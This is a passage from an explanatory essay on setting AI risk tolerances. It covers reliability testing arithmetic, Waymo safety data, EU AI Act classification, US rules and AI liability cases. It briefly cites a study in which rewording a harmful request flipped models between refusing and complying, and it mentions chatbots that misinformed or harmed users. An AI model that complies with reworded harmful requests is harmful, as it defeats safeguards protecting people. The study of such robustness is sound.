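A target as strict as one failure in a billion hours makes sense for a car because fleets are large. Suppose a country of 60 million people drives 9 billion hours a year, and each failure kills one person. At the target rate, nine people would die each year, an average risk of about 1 in 7 million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. The upper limit of that band, 1 in a million, would allow 60 deaths a year, or about 7 failures per billion hours. Braking shouldn't use the whole allowance, because it is only one of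 many functions that can kill.

### Why redundancy disappoints

Instead of building one extremely reliable system, a manufacturer can build two ordinary ones, either of which can stop the car. Suppose each of these *channels* fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as heavy rain, a power cut or a mistake in the specification. Shared causes alone would make both channels fail in 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands, or one in 20,000. This is about 50 times the failure rate given by the first calculation. A third channel vulnerable to the same causes would hardly help, just as adding another correlated AI check hardly helps.

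Making the channels more different reduces the pair's failure rate more than making each one more reliable. In this example, halving both channels' failure rates reduces the pair's rate to about one failure in 40,000 demands, while cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% reduces it to about one in 90,000.

Redundancy is harder to achieve with neural networks. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that copies of a model share its defects. They can therefore fail together, which reliability engineers call common-mode failure. If two computers run the same network, one can take over when the other breaks, but both will miss a pedestrian the network can't recognise. Combining a camera with radar is better because darkness affects radar much less, but the two may still fail together if one team designed both systems and overlooked the same situation in each.

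### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, a clean record must have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were *p* or higher:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*p*

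This is where the earlier figures for graduated autonomy came from. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requests, a company needs about 3,000 requests without a failure, which a busy chatbot might handle in an hour. To support a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, it needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even 10,000 cars driving day and night would take about 34 years.

If the system failed once, the company would have to extend the test to about 4.7/*p* trials in total, with no second failure. Even a good system can easily fail during the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/*p* trials without a failure.

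Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from this kind of arithmetic that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also rejected redundancy as a solution, because nobody can test whether two programs fail independently at such rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave the example of someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. On one standard calculation, that person should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

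Levy and Perl hope to avoid the long wait by estimating failures that have not yet occurred. Their method takes a picture in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian and adds many small random disturbances. For each one, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the method calculates how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake. It repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

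The method needs no access to the network's internals and works well for moderate probabilities. In one test on text, it estimated that a model's answer would survive 94.44% of disturbances, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. But that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples seldom reach beyond about three, so they can't show whether the distribution keeps its shape that far out.

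The margin of error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which they acknowledge is very conservative. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. A computer that processed a million a second would need 73,000 years. They also compare a failure rate per picture with a limit per hour, but converting one to the other requires knowing how often pedestrians appear and how many pictures in a row the system can safely misread. They have not yet tested the framework on a deployed braking system. The framework is a good way to find weaknesses, such as particular angles of glare, but it can't certify a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

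### What driverless cars have shown

Matching human drivers is a much easier target. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driving that far would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running around the clock at 25 miles an hour.

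Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has now driven almost that far with no one at the wheel. Its best peer-reviewed evidence covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of who was at fault. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* says the same study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

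Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 it had driven about 271 million miles in five areas, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. The true rate is uncertain with so few crashes, but even a pessimistic estimate, equivalent to eight crashes, would be a reduction of about 86%. The reduction also looks stable, since Waymo (2026) had reported 94% at 220 million miles.

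This is strong evidence that the cars are much safer than average human drivers in the places where they operate. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Even with no fatal crashes, 271 million miles would support only a fatality rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. With one fatal crash, that upper limit would be about 1.75.

Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. Their record doesn't apply to icy country roads or to another company's cars. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they have driven about 13.6 million hours. Even without one dangerous failure, that record would support a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 4.5 million hours, which is 220 times the aviation limit.

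None of this is a good reason to keep self-driving cars off the road, because a regulator that insisted on proof of 10⁻⁹ would exclude cars that could already prevent many serious injuries. But being safer than the average driver doesn't satisfy HSE's test, because the average includes people who are drunk or tired. If a cheap improvement would make the cars safer, a company in HSE's middle band would have to make it.

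### Making the proof easier

Manufacturers can often redesign a system so that they have less to prove, for example by restricting where it operates. A delivery vehicle that moves at walking pace on a fenced site can do less damage than a car, and its engineers can test most of the situations it will meet. Levy and Perl suggest that a car monitor its surroundings and stop safely if conditions go beyond those it is certified for. But the monitor can also fail, or it may misclassify an unfamiliar situation as familiar.

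A second system that does not use AI can add protection. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes such safety functions among the ways to control AI-operated equipment. Suppose an AI controls a factory robot and makes a dangerous movement once in 10,000 hours. A light beam around the robot cuts the power when someone crosses it, but fails once in 10,000 crossings. If the failures are independent, someone is in danger at most once in 100 million hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. Testing each part separately to the same confidence would take 30,000 failure-free hours for the AI and 30,000 failure-free crossings for the beam, but would guarantee only 90% confidence in the combined result.

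Independence between the AI and the beam still matters. If 1% of the AI's dangerous movements have a cause that also disables the beam, the combined rate rises to about one in a million hours. Independence is easier to argue for here than with two neural networks, because the beam doesn't use the AI's cameras, software or judgement. The arrangement works best where stopping is always safe, so it suits a robot arm that can lose power better than a car, which creates another hazard if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

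A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The evidence can include road tests, simulations, design analysis and experience with similar systems. In addition to test hours, aviation relies on a software standard that requires developers to trace and check every requirement. Engineers can't review the millions of learned numbers in a neural network in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but concluded that it can't establish the very lowest failure rates. A safety case probably helps most by letting an independent reviewer find the weakest step.

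*Staged release* means starting with a few vehicles and adding more as the evidence grows. After *n* miles without a serious crash, the rate of serious crashes is probably below 3/*n* per mile. If so, the company should expect at most 0.3 serious crashes over the next *n*/10 miles. If each stage adds a tenth to the total distance, getting from 1 million to 275 million miles takes 59 stages without a serious crash. Doubling the total at each stage would take only nine stages, but the company would have to accept up to three expected serious crashes per stage.

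These are upper limits, and a good car would do much better. Still, some of the evidence from staged release comes from exposing people in the street to a risk that nobody has yet measured. Staged release is easiest to justify when the alternative is also dangerous, as human driving is, and when the company can withdraw the cars quickly.

### Who should set the tolerance

Abbas and colleagues did not want operators to set hard limits alone. Singhal similarly objects that the developers of the most capable AI models both set their own safety thresholds and judge whether they have met them. Under the international definition Singhal cites, safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. A developer that stays within its own limits has therefore shown only that it follows its own policy.

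Levy and Perl reach a similar conclusion for cars. They want a public authority to set the permitted failure rate before anyone tests the system. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. If the manufacturer chose the rate after seeing the results, it could pick one that the car had already met.

Britain has some experience of setting risk limits in public. HSE based its criterion for disasters on the industrial site at Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the site's risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE published its limits for nuclear power because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, had argued in 1986 that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk.

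Public demand for safety does not always match the size of the risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, a consultation supported licensing adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. People may demand far more of driverless cars than of human drivers, but a risk limit that delays a safer car also causes deaths. The manufacturer usually knows most about what is technically possible, so it should supply the evidence and have a say in the limit, but a body that answers to pedestrians as well as customers should choose it. The same argument applies to medical devices.

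### What a risk budget adds

Safety engineers divide a total risk among components using a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The Delegation Risk Framework describes the method. Where any one failure is enough to cause the accident, engineers add the probabilities. Where several must happen together, they multiply them, provided the failures are independent. The framework also calls verification the weakest link for AI. The braking example supports this, since engineers can divide 10⁻⁹ among three conditions in minutes but can't confirm the result with any test.

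Staying within a risk budget also doesn't excuse a missing precaution. HSE expects established good practice regardless of the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there even if the machine runs for only a minute a day.

Gooen is right that budgets matter most here, but mainly because they influence the design. If a plan requires a neural network to fail less than once in a billion hours, the manufacturer can work out before building anything that it will never be able to prove this. It can then add a simple backup, lower the speed or keep a driver, until the network only has to fail no more than about once in 10,000 hours. A small test fleet can check that rate in a few months.

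## Regulation as a minimum and as a cost

Regulation sets the legal minimum for safeguards and creates expected costs, including fines, delays, forced redesigns and the sales lost when an authority orders a product off the market. An organisation may weigh these costs when choosing between lawful options, but not when deciding whether to obey the law.

Suppose a European company sells a tool that screens job applicants. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk AI systems. Suppose also that the company has a 5% chance of being caught if it ignores the rules, and that it would then lose €250,000 in profit while the tool is off the market, spend €150,000 on a redesign and pay a €100,000 fine. The expected cost of ignoring the rules is 5% of €500,000, or €25,000,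 which is €15,400 less than compliance at the top of the Commission's range. This calculation doesn't count harm to job applicants, whom the law is meant to protect.

The fine is a fifth of the €500,000, so a company that looks only at the maximum fine can badly underestimate what regulation might cost it.

A company can legitimately weigh compliance costs when it decides what to build. For example, a feature that ranks staff for promotion might turn an ordinary HR search tool into a high-risk system. If the feature is worth €30,000 a year and compliance costs €40,400, it takes 16 months to pay for itself, and the company may reasonably leave it out.

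### The EU AI Act as a series of questions

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for. A company can find the class of its system by answering six questions, which follow the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, with the bans and disclosure duties added:

1. Is it an AI system? Software that only follows rules its programmers wrote usually isn't.
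2. Does the Act ban this use?
3. Is the system a safety component of a product under EU safety law, or such a product itself, and must an outside body assess that product before sale? If so, it is high-risk.
4. Does the use appear in Annex III, a list covering eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement? If so, it is high-risk unless an exception applies.
5. Is the task minor enough for the exception?
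6. Does the system talk to people or generate content? If so, disclosure duties may apply, even if the system isn't high-risk.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. An employer may not, for instance, use AI to infer boredom from employees' faces, although the ban has an exception for medical and safety uses.

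The exception in the fifth question covers systems that pose no significant risk because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. One example of a narrow procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields, is turning unstructured data into structured data. A program that copies applicants' qualifications from their CVs into a form might therefore qualify.

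A program that ranks the applicants would not qualify for the exception, because the exception never covers *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* therefore warns employers to expect limited relief from it. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons before launch and register the system.

Having a recruiter check the ranking doesn't change the system's risk class either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system needs human oversight, but oversight alone cannot make it low-risk. This seems right, given that the scoring formula discussed earlier put an agent that makes large wire transfers in the lowest tier merely because someone had to approve each one, without evidence that the approver caught mistakes.

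These guidelines matter because much of the Act's wording is vague. The Act required the European Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

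The dates have also moved. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for uses on the list and by 12 months for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The current dates, from the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, are:

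| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure duties, including for chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### What high-risk status requires

Most duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds a screening tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

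The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the provider of a high-risk system to:

- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- examine the training data for bias
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- build in automatic logging, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months
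- state the system's accuracy in the instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it
- protect it against errors and attacks.

Before launch, the provider must also show that the system meets these requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider assesses the system itself. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that the employer is using the system.

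Two of the requirements nearly oblige the provider to set a risk budget. The provider must reduce the residual risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", and must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify a number for either. The maker of a screening tool might decide that it may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and then test whether it stays within that limit. These requirements give some support to Gooen's view that regulation makes budgeting essential at the top of the ranking. But here they apply to a tool that only the company's own recruiters use, so the audience is again a poor guide to the stakes.

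Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of the high-risk and disclosure duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million for breaching its high-risk duties, and a small one with a turnover of €20 million could pay up to €600,000. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was when they set the actual fine.

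### Four systems

| System | How the questions apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document search | Not banned, not part of a product, not on the list | No high-risk duties |
| Applicant screening | On the list under employment, and ranking people is profiling | High-risk from 2 December 2027 |
| Support chat for a shop | Not on the list, but it talks to customers | Disclosure since 2 August 2026 |
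| AI that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes | A safety component in a product that needs outside approval | High-risk from 2 August 2028, mainly under vehicle law |

The owner of the document search still has one duty, which is to take measures to support employees' understanding of AI. Since July 2026, it no longer has to ensure that they have a sufficient level of knowledge.

The search tool also becomes high-risk, without any change to its software, if a recruiter starts using it to compare candidates and the company adopts this as one of the tool's purposes. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. The company should therefore say clearly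 what the search is for and keep CVs out of its index, which also helps to keep the stakes low.

The support chat must make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty is the same whether the chat only explains the refund policy or can also pay refunds, although a chat that can pay refunds can lose far more money. If the shop also let the chat decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the chat would become high-risk.

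The braking system has the highest stakes of the four, yet very little of the AI Act applies to it directly. The Act lists EU vehicle approval law in Section B of Annex I, a group of product laws for which it leaves nearly all the duties to the sector's own rules. When the Commission writes new rules for AI in vehicles, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. A supplier that read only the AI Act would therefore miss most of its duties.

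Factory robots are moving to the same arrangement. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

If a language model only helped write the braking software, and the car runs ordinary code that engineers have inspected, that code is probably not an AI system. The answer to the first question would then be no, and the supplier would have to meet the usual vehicle rules and engineering standards.

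### Where the legal class and the stakes disagree

The hospital's translation aid could kill a patient, but it probably isn't classed as high-risk. Translation is not on the list, and the tool is unlikely to count as a medical device because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. An agent like the one at PocketOS probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk either, unless the servers it managed were critical infrastructure. The class depends on the system's purpose, and the access key that made the agent dangerous was not part of that purpose.

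The European Commission's draft has a similar example about lending. It classes an AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not one that assesses a company's owner as personal guarantor of a loan to the company, because the company is the main beneficiary. Yet the owner might lose their home if the company doesn't repay, while an ordinary borrower might only be refused a small credit card.

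The Act also puts very different deployments in the same class. A café that uses AI to rank ten applicants for a summer job has a high-risk system, and so does a bank that ranks 100,000 applicants a year. The Act lets small companies simplify their documentation, but the number of people affected doesn't change the class.

For products, the class follows the stakes more closely. The July amendment excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. In an example from the European Commission's draft, AI that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a higher bill.

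Levy and Perl summarise three of the criticisms legal scholars have made of the Act's categories. Ebers considers the categories rigid and objects that providers largely certify themselves. Wachter argues that industry lobbying produced broad exceptions for listed uses. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that lawmakers conflated acceptable risk with trustworthiness, which also depends on whether people have good reason to trust the institutions involved.

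The case for a fixed list is that it takes little work to apply and gives the same answer in every EU country. According to the Commission's draft, it also spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. Another reason, which the draft doesn't emphasise, is that a company that assessed the stakes itself would gain by understating them.

Lawmakers also took the stakes into account. Before the Commission adds a use to the list, it must consider how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether it can be reversed and whether the victims are vulnerable or unable to opt out. An organisation should consider nearly the same factors for its own deployment. But the Commission considers them once for each kind of use, so it cannot account for a particular company's access keys or number of applicants.

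A fixed list seems a reasonable way to set a minimum, because a company can make up for it when the list leaves out a use that needs safeguards. A hospital can add safeguards to a translation aid that the law overlooks, but the café can't remove the legal duties from its ranking tool. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about the cost of listing too many uses than a hospital needs to worry about the list being too short. The main danger for the hospital is treating the aid's absence from the list as evidence that it is harmless.

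### How the Act fits agents

Agents fit this system badly. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They argue that lawmakers tacitly assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it is obvious who is responsible for each duty.

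An AI agent's good record in one office can be a poor guide to its performance in another, even when the task is the same. In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude first lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. With newer models and better oversight, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but a provider that tested the agent only in Anthropic's offices could have documented its performance accurately and still misled the newspaper.

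Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may connect it to a payment system. The agent's builder may not know about the payments, and the deployer may not know how the model behaves in difficult conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these information gaps, and that measures such as accuracy and consistency are not enough to show whether an agent will carry out a long task reliably.

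Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist. This works when the agents have a known purpose, but a general office agent may sort both invoices and CVs. Under the draft's interpretation of the rules for broad tools, its provider would have to consistently exclude sorting CVs or treat the whole agent as high-risk. If the final guidelines keep that interpretation, many more agents could be classed as high-risk than their builders expect.

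### Two American approaches

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Colorado passed one of the closest state equivalents in 2024, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the law's start date, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, including hiring, promotion and pay, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced the old internal governance requirements with transparency and consumer rights, much as in US law on credit reports. An applicant who loses an opportunity because of a screening tool should get an explanation. Companies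 also can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to one another.

As of early December 2026, the law has been enacted but is not yet in force. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. LawFuel reports that the state cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it, and that xAI will make this request only once the rules are final. Employers should therefore prepare for January, though enforcement may not begin until some time later.

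The same screening tool therefore creates most of its work before launch in the EU, while in Colorado much of the work comes after a decision, when the company has to explain the result. An explanation can't prevent the first wrong rejection, but it may help the applicant notice that the tool misread their work history, which the recruiter had no reason to check.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, draws a different line. Under a law from 2016, software that supports medical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

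1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and shows the relevant studies can meet all four conditions. A program that finds tumours in X-rays fails the first, and one that advises patients directly fails the third. Software for emergencies usually fails the fourth, because the doctor has no time to review anything. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for software that offers only one recommendation. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software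 meets the other conditions.

If the software is a medical device, the maker often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. For a moderate-risk device, this usually means showing that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Later changes may need permission too, which can delay updates to AI that changes often. The maker can reduce the delay by asking the FDA to approve a plan for future changes.

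Human review therefore affects how software is classified much more under the FDA's rule than under the AI Act. A doctor's ability to check the advice can exempt software from regulation altogether, whereas a tool that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter checks its output. The FDA's condition demands more than an "approve" button, since the doctor must be able to see the reasons for the advice. But people don't always check what they are able to check, as the invented cases in court filings show. A hospital that uses exempt software should measure how many planted errors its doctors catch, because the exemption doesn't depend on any such test.

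### Paying now or paying later

Companies often have to choose safeguards before they know which rules will apply. Suppose a company can build logging and documentation into a new system now for $10,000. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that it will have to add them later for $60,000. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × $60,000 = $18,000, so building now saves $8,000 on average. Building now is cheaper on average as long as the chance of needing them is above one in six.

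The result depends on what the $10,000 buys. Suppose $3,000 of it pays for logging and basic notes, which would cost $40,000 to add later because engineers would have to rebuild parts of the system and reconstruct old decisions. The remaining $7,000 pays for formal documents, which would cost $20,000 if written later.

| What the company builds now | Cost now | Expected later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
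| Nothing | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Logging and notes | $3,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Everything | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

The best choice is to build the logging now and leave the formal documents until the rules are clearer, because the logs are useful even if no rule requires them.

The table assumes that work done now will satisfy the later rules. If the rules differ and the full $10,000 package saves only half of the $60,000, its expected benefit falls to $9,000, which is less than it costs. Colorado changed its rules in this way, so a company that had already prepared the internal governance required by the 2024 law did some of that work for a duty that no longer exists. Its records of how the tool reached each decision should still help it explain those decisions under the new law.

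Waiting is also cheaper if the company will get enough notice. Suppose it will learn a year before the deadline whether the rules apply, and could then do all the work in an orderly way for $20,000. The expected cost of waiting is $6,000, less than the cost in any row of the table. The EU's postponement gave companies more time, but not much more certainty. Providers that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research.

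The delay also creates an odd incentive. A system already in use when the high-risk duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. A company could therefore save money by launching a screening tool in November 2027 and then avoiding large improvements, but applicants would have to live with the tool's faults for longer.

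These calculations apply only while the duty is uncertain. Once a company knows it will need the logs by a certain date, it has to build them, though it can still choose the cheapest time to do so.

### Why compliance does not show that a system is safe enough

A system can comply simply because no rule covers its main danger, which is probably true of the translation aid. Rules that do apply may still not set a level of safety. Levy and Perl point out that no major regulatory framework for AI specifies in numbers how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and the provider to declare it. A provider can truthfully declare in the instructions that a screening tool judges 95% of applicants correctly, but the tool still misjudges 5,000 out of 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on who those applicants are, what they lose and whether anyone corrects the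 mistakes.

The evidence behind a compliance file can also be weaker than it looks. Levy and Perl cite a study in which trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases. Newer models may be steadier, but a provider that tests only one wording can't tell whether its own model is. A company that buys the system should repeat the tests with its own data and users, even if the provider has completed every document the law requires.

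A system with incomplete paperwork is not necessarily dangerous. A carefully designed screening tool without a registration number may be better for job applicants than a registered one. An employer is still not allowed to use it where the law requires registration, because if employers could exempt themselves by claiming to be careful, the law would set no minimum.

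## Liability and insurance as a price on harm

A company that complies with every regulation may still have to compensate the people its AI system harms. A regulator can fine a company before anyone is hurt, but *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, normally arises only afterwards. A company that expects to pay has a financial reason to prevent the harm, even if no regulator has thought of the danger. But the amount it expects to pay can be far less or far more than the harm it causes.

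### Negligence and strict liability

Under a rule of *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays however careful it was. Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million harm from 1% to 0.2%, which prevents an average loss of $8,000. If the company always pays what it owes, its expected yearly costs are:

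| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Negligence | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The company buys the safeguard under either rule. The $2,000 difference in the last column is the residual risk, which the company bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

The liability rule also affects whether the company deploys the system at all. Suppose the system is worth $6,000 a year to the company and nothing to anyone else. The safeguard and the remaining harm together cost $7,000, so society would be better off without the system. A strictly liable company would drop it, but a company liable only for negligence would pay only for the safeguard, so it would keep the system and earn $1,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, makes the same point about negligence in general. A company that takes due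 care doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may engage in a risky activity when it shouldn't.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care in American law comes from a dispute about the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

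In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

This closely resembles the marginal rule, under which an organisation adds safeguards until the next one would cost more than it saves. Hand counted more than money as a burden, writing that the barge must not be the attendant's "prison". He also noted that the danger was greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but he put no figures into the formula.

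Taken literally, the formula compares the burden with the whole expected loss, although most precautions prevent only part of it. In the earlier example of automated tests and a second check, the check would cost $9,000 and prevent $8,000 of the $10,000 loss remaining after the tests. The literal formula requires the check because $9,000 is less than $10,000, although the marginal rule rejects it. The Second Circuit was more careful when it divided the damages. An attendant could have prevented the sinking but not the collision, so the barge's owner recovered all of its collision damage and only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking.

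Courts also judge precautions one at a time and after an accident. A company may have compared several packages of safeguards and sensibly chosen the tests alone, but the victim's lawyers will ask about the missing check. Everyone in court knows the accident happened, which makes it seem more likely than it was. Suppose a check costs $20,000 and would prevent 80% of a $1 million harm. At the true probability of 1%, it saves an expected $8,000, and the company is right to reject it. If the jury believes the probability was 5%, the expected saving appears to be $40,000, and the company looks negligent.

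The court held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. It left open whether the owner also needed one at night, because the custom of the harbour might decide that. A company that can show it followed good practice may therefore be in a better position than one that can show only a favourable calculation.

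### Who answers for the system

Courts have started to apply these rules to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer-facing chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

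The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, which would be a good safeguard in an internal document search. But the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found Air Canada negligent without asking what a more accurate chatbot would have cost. As a small-claims ruling, the decision doesn't bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal.

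In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death.

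In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, even though it wasn't doing the hiring itself. A supplier therefore can't assume that only its customers will be held liable for its tool.

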